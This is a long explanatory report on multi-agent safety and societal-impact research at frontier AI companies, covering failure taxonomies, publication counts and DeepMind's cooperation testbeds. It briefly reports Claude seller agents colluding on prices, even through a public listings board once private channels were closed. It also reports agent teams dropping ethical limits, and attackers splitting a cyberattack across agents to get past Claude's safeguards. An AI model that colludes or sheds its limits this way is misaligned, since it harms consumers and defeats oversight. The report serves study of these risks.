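# Research on multi-agent interaction and societal effects inside frontier AI companies

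## What is this research, and why is it called neglected?

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of their published safety research is about one model at a time. A smaller part is about how AI systems interact with one another and how AI affects people, work and public life.

Testing how models interact requires a different method from testing a single model. To find out whether a model gives dangerous advice, researchers can ask it for a poison recipe, reword the request a few hundred times, and count the answers that would help a poisoner. Those answers contain all the information they need. But suppose a thousand copies of the same model each run a shop and trade with one another. Every message may be polite and harmless, and customers may still overpay because the copies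 have settled on a common price. To find that out, researchers have to set up the market and observe how the copies trade.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three to eight sellers, each run by Anthropic's model Claude. The sellers had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers closed every channel, the sellers used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. A test of one seller alone would have missed this behaviour, because collusion requires more than one seller.

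In this field, an agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal, such as booking a trip or writing and running a program, whereas a chatbot might only answer a question. Multi-agent safety is the study and reduction of harms that arise from interactions between agents.

Two related fields also study the people who use AI or are affected by it. Sociotechnical evaluation means testing an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. A chatbot can answer every medical question correctly in a laboratory and still do harm in a clinic if patients describe their symptoms badly or doctors stop checking its answers. Societal impact research is the empirical study of what deployed AI does to people, work and institutions. It often depends on usage data, the records of what people do with a product, which normally only the company holds. For example, in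 the research agenda of its Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) asks what happens to a population's beliefs when a large part of it consults the same few models, a question that can't be answered by studying a single conversation.

### How groups of agents fail

The standard vocabulary comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI. The report sorts failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Seven of its 44 authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

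Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but not if they mix the two. Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination between two copies of GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the copies on conflicting rules, the result shows that miscoordination can happen but is little evidence of how often it would.

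Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with a wasteful outcome, meaning that another available outcome would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The report's example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everybody has one, nobody can book and the tables stand empty. Like overfishing, this is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

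Collusion is cooperation between parties when the public needs them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues take these figures as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their prices to collude. The station owners need not have planned this, since a program that adjusts prices for profit can learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

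Progress in AI should affect these failures differently. Agents that share a goal and can talk can easily avoid miscoordination, because one can announce a plan for the others to follow and none has a reason to lie. Conflict and collusion come from incentives, and Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may make both worse. A company that only builds better models can therefore expect to eliminate some miscoordination along the way, but it cannot expect the same for price-fixing.

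Some problems can arise even when the agents are simple. In 2011 two basic pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Hammond and colleagues list such feedback loops among seven risk factors that make groups of agents more likely to fail. The list also includes private information and the difficulty of making promises that others can trust.

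### The agenda of 2020

Much of this thinking goes back to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, and the lead author, Allan Dafoe, was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

They began by noting that the famous successes of multi-agent AI were in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. By their rough count, around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare among possible situations. If two players each have two options and rank the outcomes from best to worst, they can face 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority they have some interest in common.

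Dafoe and colleagues proposed that AI research should work on four things that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. Their example of commitment is a car trying to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. The driver in the next lane will make room only if the car can credibly commit to moving on rather than staying in that lane. Without that commitment, both miss an arrangement that would benefit them.

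They also distinguished this work from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system act as the people it serves intend. They called alignment a "vertical" problem, with a human above and a machine below. Cooperation is a "horizontal" problem because it involves several people or organisations, each with their own agents, whose preferences all count. Someone could solve the vertical problem completely without making progress on the horizontal one.

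The agenda included a warning, which still applies, that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude outsiders and is hard to separate from skill at coercion. Anthropic's price-fixing sellers, for example, were cooperating effectively with each other.

### Does a safe model make a safe group?

The case for more multi-agent work starts from the logical point that two agents that serve their owners faithfully will still fight if the owners' interests diverge, just as two honest lawyers can drag their clients through a ruinous lawsuit. Hammond and colleagues go further, drawing on theoretical work to argue that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes together even when their objectives are very similar.

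A group of agents can also do things that none of its members would knowingly do. An attacker can split a cyberattack into innocent-looking steps and give each one to a different agent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review by Anderson that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, describes a hacking group that split up an espionage campaign this way to get past Claude's safeguards.

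Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so their mistakes don't cancel out the way they partly do among people, who act differently in the same position. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. That was harmless, but a misjudgement about risk or scarce resources would be shared just as widely.

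The most direct evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), most of whose lead authors work at Anthropic. The study compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks in two settings, a consultancy that proposes business solutions and a software team that builds products. The teams were better at reaching the business goal but worse at keeping to the standards of behavior set for them. The transcripts suggest that division of labor contributed to this, because agents given a narrow part of the job focused on that part and dropped the ethical limits on the whole. Well-behaved agents also failed to correct badly behaved ones.

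*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) extends the argument from groups to societies. It holds that even a well-behaved group of agents can have bad effects once it meets competition, changing incentives and institutions built for people. Shen and colleagues experimented on today's imperfect models, so their results support only the claim that such models can behave worse together than alone. The stronger claim, that perfect models would also fail together, rests on theory and on the fact that the agents' owners disagree with one another.

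The opposing view is that the problem of a single misaligned model comes first and deserves most of the effort. Großmann quotes an uncompromising version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. The argument is that contracts, norms and courts only work on parties whose behavior responds to them, so if developers cannot control what a very capable system is trying to do, nobody can rely on rules to govern how it deals with others. Aligned agents, by contrast, might help people negotiate, draft agreements and monitor institutions, which would ease part of the cooperation problem.

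Google DeepMind's own safety plan follows a milder version. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide severe risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks", which they define as harms from many interacting people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They call structural risks a much bigger category but leave them out of scope, because each often needs its own remedy and many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They add that alignment research would also help with these risks, since regulators can demand more of models that developers know how to steer.

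Some experts doubt that multi-agent risk is a separate category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" and thought that controls on each deployed system could deal with problems such as coordinated cyberattacks. Another participant expected people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose combined behaviour nobody intended. If the first participant is right, good safety work on individual models would address most multi-agent risk.

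The disagreement is largely about who can fix a group failure. Shah and colleagues have a good point about markets and arms races, which no laboratory can fix alone, but their argument is weaker for the agent groups that exist now. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* notes that in most present cases a single actor runs the whole team of agents. Shen and colleagues studied teams of this kind. The developer can work in training on getting such a team to keep its ethical limits when it divides up a job, without a treaty or new institution.

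Believing that alignment is the more important problem doesn't settle how to spend the next research budget either, because one more researcher might still achieve more in a nearly empty field than in a crowded one. The two camps also overlap. Dafoe, who led the 2020 agenda, co-wrote the DeepMind plan that leaves structural risks aside.

### Why the field has stayed small

This research is called neglected because little of it has been done relative to the problem. Hammond and colleagues give two reasons. Groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and most ran in controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Researchers also already had more unsolved problems with single models than they could handle.

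Financial and reputational incentives also contribute to the neglect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined how each type of safety research could help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful. They found almost nothing on multi-agent safety in the companies' published safety papers and saw little prospect that the incentives to work on it would improve. Hammond and colleagues argue that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, so a company that pays to reduce them shares the benefit with its rivals.

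The first of these reasons has weakened as companies have more agents work together. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the company's past decade as one spent on individual models and announces, with several partners, up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. Routine testing has changed less. In August 2026, Anderson looked at system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, he found only one multi-agent evaluation in use, a simulated contest between vending businesses.

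A few teams do most of the work inside the companies. Google DeepMind has sociotechnical researchers who study models and their users together, and multi-agent researchers including Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who co-wrote both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 risk report. Anthropic has a Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, and an Economics team, which tracks its effects on individuals, firms and economies. OpenAI has an Economic Research team.

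What these teams can achieve depends partly on how much of their companies' published research they produce. It also depends on whether a company keeps its team when priorities change and lets it publish results that hurt the business. Their influence can be judged by whether companies change products, or governments change rules, because of their findings.

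## How much of the companies' published research is it?

Research on how AI agents treat one another makes up between zero and a few per cent of published safety research, depending on who counts and how. Research on people and society makes up a larger share at Anthropic, where two teams account for nearly a quarter of the posts on its research page. There seems to be no recent count that separates out either subject for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

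These figures were counted under very different rules, which explain much of the gap between them. Anyone counting has to decide which documents qualify, which company each belongs to, and how to count a paper that fits several subjects.

### The zero of 2024

The figure of zero comes from Delaney and colleagues, who collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if the company had put it on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation, provided that the paper also helped with building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They read through the companies' websites and used a program to search arXiv, a public server for research papers, for titles containing certain safety terms. This gave them 80 papers, and they put each one in the best-fitting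 of 11 categories.

| Category | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
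| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match the information it holds | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
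| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The table covers a period that ended more than two years ago. It also leaves out research on societal impact, such as studies of how ChatGPT affects office work, because Delaney and colleagues excluded work on AI systems already in use and on the settings in which people use them.

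The zero for multi-agent safety is harder to interpret. DeepMind's researchers had published on the subject in those years. Delaney and colleagues cite "Melting Pot 2.0", a set of simulated games for testing whether agents cooperate, along with papers on norms and cooperation. They also mention DeepMind's Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, which did not describe its own work as safety research. They explain in a footnote why none of these papers entered the dataset. Some had a first author from outside DeepMind, some had no link from DeepMind's website, and some, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", had titles without any of the search terms.

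So a DeepMind paper about whether agents cooperate could be left out of the count because of its playful title. Four of the works that Delaney and colleagues cite in this passage date from the period they covered. Adding those four would raise multi-agent safety from zero to about 5%, above honesty and power-seeking. That figure would overstate the area's share, since a broader search would also have found more papers in the other categories. But four papers can change the result this much, so it is a weak basis for ranking research areas.

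The search did miss papers elsewhere. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, presented the study on the online forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data lacked about half of the company's interpretability work from the period. Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had found the missing papers and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. He had also let each company decide what to call a paper, so the study counted the short interpretability updates that Anthropic's website listed as papers but not comparable notes that Google DeepMind published as blog posts. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the dataset, and this difference in labels may explain some of its lead.

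The first version of the study included only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded relevant ones. A corrected version, finished in September 2024, included 80. The number of empty categories fell from three to two, and multi-agent safety was still one of them.

The count suggests fairly strongly that the three companies did not present multi-agent work as safety research in those years, but it is poor evidence that they did no multi-agent work.

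### What a company gains from the work

Because companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind. It would gain most from research on human feedback. Training on people's judgements makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer, so a company would pay for it even if it had no interest in safety.

Companies have less incentive to work on multi-agent safety because blame for failures is harder to assign. If a model gives a user instructions for making a weapon, it is clear which company is responsible. But suppose a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, built by different developers, get stuck in a negotiation and the hospital runs out of gloves. Each developer can blame the other. A company therefore earns little credit for preventing such a failure and may escape most of the blame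 if it happens. Regulators also have difficulty deciding which company a rule should apply to, so they put little pressure on companies to do this work.

The research may also require rival developers to test their systems together. Delaney and colleagues note that this could raise antitrust concerns, although the law often allows rivals to cooperate when the public benefits, as in setting technical standards. Discouraging such research could work against the aims of competition law, since the research could help companies learn how to stop their agents from fixing prices.

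Usefulness is an incentive in the other direction, because people who use agents to do things for them want agents that can deal with other agents. Delaney and colleagues expected this to matter more as companies built more autonomous systems.

However, this incentive favours only part of the field. A customer who runs a team of agents will notice if they get in one another's way, so a company has a commercial reason to prevent miscoordination. A shopkeeper whose agent colludes on prices has no reason to complain, and the shoppers who overpay may not be the AI company's customers at all. If companies followed only their incentives, they would greatly improve how agents work together but do little about collusion.

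The companies don't follow only their incentives, as Anthropic's experiment with price-fixing sellers shows. Delaney and colleagues accept that the values of a company's staff and leaders can lead it to do more safety research than benefits the company. They leave values out of their analysis because it is hard to base predictions on them and they may weaken as more money is at stake. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggested to Delaney and colleagues that the companies' leaders were more interested in the subject than the publication record implied.

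### Research on AI in use

A broader count includes the research on deployed products that the 2024 study left out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Strauss and colleagues kept the papers with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "governance" in the title or abstract, then had an OpenAI model judge which of those were about making AI safer or more reliable. That left 1,178 papers, about 12% of the total.

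Many AI papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so crediting each institution with a full paper would count some papers many times. For most of their results, Strauss and colleagues instead used fractional authorship, which divides each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The method gives every author equal weight, so someone who led a project for a year counts as much as someone who commented on a draft.

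The study gives three different totals for the companies' generative AI papers: 2,157, 1,527 and 1,272. The first counts whole papers, and the other two use fractional authorship. The two fractional totals differ by 255, which is exactly the fractional count of corporate safety papers, so the row labeled "All Generative AI" seems to leave those papers out. If so, 1,527 is the right total, and safety papers made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI research, compared with about an eighth at the universities.

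By this measure the companies did proportionately more safety research than the universities, but very little of it was about situations in which people get hurt. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors, copyright and similar topics, and found 67 corporate papers, about 4% of the 1,527. Only six dealt with behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

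The 4% is a rough figure because a keyword search includes some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. A paper about using a language model to summarise hospital notes matches the medical list even if it never mentions harm to patients. Of all the medical matches, from companies and universities together, only 26% were safety papers under the study's classification. A paper on lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night could easily contain none of the words on the list.

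Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future models. They argue that the companies that know most about the harm their products do also have the most to lose from publishing it. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, reached only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also note that outsiders can rarely get usage data, which would explain the universities' low figure. This lack of data may limit publication as much as commercial incentives do.

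Strauss and colleagues also sorted each safety paper into one of eight categories. Most corporate work fell under testing or alignment. The smallest categories were multi-agent and agentic safety, policy and governance, and risks after deployment. Since the multi-agent category also included papers on the safety of single agents, the number of papers on interactions between agents must have been even smaller. Because each paper had only one label, some societal work was counted elsewhere. Several well-cited papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, were placed under alignment and other headings.

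These results don't independently confirm the 2024 zero. Strauss and colleagues took part of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from Delaney and colleagues' collection. For the other institutions, they searched an academic database for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". DeepMind's work on agents that learn by playing simulated games often uses no language model, so this search would have missed much of the same research.

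### The conferences

A much newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (July 2026), covers the whole field. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and put 45 of those under multi-agent safety. That is just under 2% of the safety papers, compared with 28% for interpretability and 20% for alignment training.

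The 45 papers come from all kinds of institutions. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, though the search for affiliations missed roughly one in ten. The published totals don't divide each company's papers by subject, so they don't show how many of the 45 came from each company. They suggest multi-agent safety is a small subject everywhere. Corporate incentives can't be the whole reason, since most of the people writing these papers work outside the companies.

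Safety research as a whole has meanwhile grown from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Much of that growth was in research on attacking and defending single models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability fell from 56% to about a third over the same years, as chatbots spread and researchers turned to protecting them from misuse.

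Conference papers are a poor guide to some kinds of safety research. The July count found nine papers on control and five on model organisms, both fewer than on multi-agent safety. The count comes with a warning that much safety work appears only as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. It also excludes studies that companies publish on their own websites.

Societal research is even easier to miss. The July count classifies ethics and fairness separately from safety, and even a search for ethics papers at the big machine-learning conferences would find a narrow selection. *Whose Safety?* reports that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy. Work on governance, public participation and accountability appears at FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI.

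Safety and ethics researchers also mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. A company's study of how chatbots affect voters could belong to either field, and whether it counts as safety research may depend on who its authors usually write with and where they submit it.

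### What the companies list themselves

Anthropic is the easiest of the three companies to examine because it sorts its publications by team. On 11 November 2026, its research page listed 222 posts from seven teams. The Societal Impacts team had 25 and the Economics team had 26. Together they made up 23% of the total, the same share as the Alignment team, which had 51.

The share of societal and economic work rises to 29% without the posts from Engineering (28) and Science (19), two teams that don't mainly study safety or social effects. The totals cover everything the page lists, regardless of date, so they can't show whether the share is growing or shrinking.

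This 23% and the zero of 2024 don't show that the companies have changed course, because the two figures measure different subjects. Delaney and colleagues excluded societal research by definition, so work by Anthropic's Societal Impacts team could not have affected their result. None of the seven teams has multi-agent safety as its subject, so when Anthropic publishes a study of agents dealing with one another, the post counts towards some other team's total. The units differ too. A Societal Impacts post counts as one whether it presents a study in which nearly 81,000 people described what they want from AI or describes a pilot that gave outside researchers access to usage data.

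Newer comparisons that include Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't count each subject separately. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind into safety and everything else, by title alone. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But the comparison left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes a good deal of safety work, and it compared blog posts from two companies with papers from the third. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its research regardless of how much safety work it does.

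Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a guide to the field, lists 21 selected outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and left out policy and misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of counting their papers. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. One indicator covers technical safety research. It belongs to the existential safety group, in which Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. No indicator deals specifically with research on groups of agents or on AI's effects on work and public life.

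### What no count can see

Counting papers gives important and minor papers the same weight. Stein-Perlman called the method crude because it ignores how good a paper is and sometimes misses valuable work in other forms. Citations partly correct for this. In Strauss and colleagues' data, corporate papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, so a few papers from a company can have a disproportionate influence on a field. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and a finding that led a company to change its product might receive very few.

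Unpublished research is a larger gap. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for keeping safety work private. It may also make models more capable and so help competitors, it may help attackers or foreign governments, or nobody may want to spend weeks writing it up. Some of these reasons apply strongly to research on groups of agents. A method that stops fifty agents from overwriting one another's code is worth money, so the company that discovers it has good reason to build it into a product and not publish it. A company that does a great deal of multi-agent research could therefore have very little of it in its publication count. The reasons for not publishing findings about harm to users are different, and include the company's power to hold a paper back.

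These counts don't measure staff or computing budgets either. A team of ten economists may publish as many papers as a team of two. An experiment in which hundreds of agents trade for weeks may use far more computing power than a survey, but each counts as one paper.

The number of papers can be a poor guide to the amount of effort, most clearly in the best-staffed part of safety research. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work, "in some sense", on improving models by adjusting their outputs after the initial training. Much of the work on human feedback is of this kind, and the 2024 count includes 31 papers on human feedback over two and a half years.

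## How does Google DeepMind test whether agents cooperate?

Google DeepMind tests cooperation by putting agents into simulated worlds where selfish behavior is rewarded in the short run and recording what they do. In its researchers' 2017 experiments, two simple agents competed for apples. Melting Pot, released in 2021, is a collection of small video games that tests how agents behave with strangers. Concordia, released in 2023, uses language models that act by describing what they want to do. Melting Pot and Concordia are testbeds, reusable environments in which researchers can compare different agents on the same tasks.

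### A social dilemma in numbers

Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means acting selfishly, and neither knows what the other will choose. They earn these points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 4 |
| **You defect** | You get 4, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

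You earn one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if they cooperate, 1 instead of 0 if they defect). The same is true for the other player, so if both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the conditions that make a game a social dilemma, using four payoffs: R, the reward when both players cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; T, the temptation payoff from exploiting a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff for the exploited player.

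| Condition | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Cooperating together beats defecting together | 3 > 1 |
| R > S | Cooperating together beats being exploited | 3 > 0 |
| 2R > T + S | Cooperating together beats taking turns to exploit each other | 6 > 4 |
| T > R or P > S | Players have a reason to defect: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S) | 4 > 3 and 1 > 0 |

The last condition requires only one of the two reasons, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Another game, the Stag Hunt, has only fear. Two hunters do best by chasing a stag together, but a hunter whose partner doesn't turn up goes hungry. A believable promise from the partner to come removes that fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a believable promise isn't enough, because a player who trusts it still gains a point by defecting.

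### Fighting over apples

Real dilemmas usually involve many choices. A fishing crew exhausts a fishery through thousands of small decisions, and has to learn how to fish while deciding how much to take. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the four conditions to an agent's whole way of playing, called its policy, rather than to single moves. They called the result a sequential social dilemma.

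In DeepMind's game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam at the other. A hit earns no points, but an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while, and the other can collect all the apples. The agents trained for 40 million steps using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The researchers measured aggression by how often each agent fired.

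Agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. They weren't programmed to be hostile when apples were scarce, but learned to be because it got them more apples. When apples were so plentiful that one agent couldn't pick them all, the agents had no reason to fight and did not learn to.

To check that the game was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues paired peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful, and aggressive agents, trained where apples were scarce, in every combination. Their average scores filled the four cells of a payoff table like the one above. In most cases where the payoffs met the conditions, the table was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed came from the chance to take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents each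 had some because they kept knocking each other out.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned a larger reward if both were close by at the capture. Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because the larger networks helped them learn the harder skill in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. So greater capability need not lead to more conflict, and its effect may depend on whether fighting or cooperating takes more skill.

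The networks were tiny, and Leibo and colleagues compared their behaviour to habit rather than conscious deliberation. The experiment gives researchers a good reason to vary scarcity when they test modern language models, but it doesn't show that those models would fight over scarce computing time.

### Melting Pot: cooperation with strangers

Agents that train together adapt to one another, so their results in training can be misleading. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Either way, the cars will have to deal with human drivers and rival companies' cars.

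A Melting Pot test has three parts. The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. The focal population is the group of agents under test. The background population is a group of other agents, or bots, with fixed behavior. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.

Researchers first train their focal agents in the substrate without the bots, using any method and for as long as they like. DeepMind trains the bots separately to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning only when others clean, and checks that they do. Researchers then put both groups into one game without further training. In some scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and a few bots join them. In others, the focal agents are the minority and have to work out the bots' conventions.

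The score is the average reward of the focal agents, not counting what the strangers collect. If four focal agents collect 10, 20, 30 and 40 apples, their average is 25. To make games comparable, the researchers rescale the averages so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on the test itself. If those two averaged 5 and 45 apples, an average of 25 would become a score of 0.5.

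One example is the game Clean Up, in which seven players eat apples from an orchard beside a river that steadily fills with pollution. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it while the others go on eating, so each player would prefer that someone else clean.

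*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a Clean Up scenario in which four focal agents meet three bots that eat and never clean, so the focal agents have to do all the cleaning. A good solution is for all four to clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them and some remain when the cleaners return. In another scenario, three focal agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning, whether or not the focal agents help. The focal agents should just eat, since more cleaning would waste time. An agent that always cleans or never cleans therefore can't do well in both scenarios.

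The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, ranging from pure competition to pure teamwork. One substrate uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the table above but lets players cooperate partially. Players collect green items for cooperation and red ones for defection, and the proportion of each determines how much they cooperate. A player with three green items and one red who meets a player with only green ones earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 points, and the other player earns 2.25.

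Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others, which they called prosocial, on the group's average reward. The main surprise was that the prosocial agents scored lower overall. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them in the tests. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Both results held in version 2.0, so neither kind of training is enough by itself.

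Some scores can be misleading. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that it stretched the scale, which made every trained agent appear to do well. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and saw that none had learned to cooperate.

### How to win without cooperating

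A public contest in 2023 exposed a more serious problem with the score. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The teams worked on four substrates, including Clean Up, and the final evaluation used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents.

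The winning entry used rules its makers had written by hand for each of the four games, with no learning. The rules included a way to tell fellow team members from strangers. Videos of the contest show why this is useful in a game about dividing up land, where two focal agents first eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory peacefully.

More generally, teams whose agents earned a lot often left the strangers badly off, especially if the agents used handwritten rules. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards. Like Anthropic's price-fixing sellers, the contestants' agents could succeed by cooperating with each other at the expense of outsiders.

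Measuring the strangers' rewards as well would have helped, as the 2021 paper had already suggested. That paper found that prosocial agents usually left strangers better off. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare and score each game separately, because the top two teams had excelled in a few games and done very badly in others. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reanalysed the entries, estimating a profile of each one's cooperative abilities instead of relying on a single score.

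### Concordia: cooperation in words

Melting Pot's agents see coloured squares and move around a grid, but they can't make a promise or argue about a price. Concordia, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), uses language models as its agents instead.

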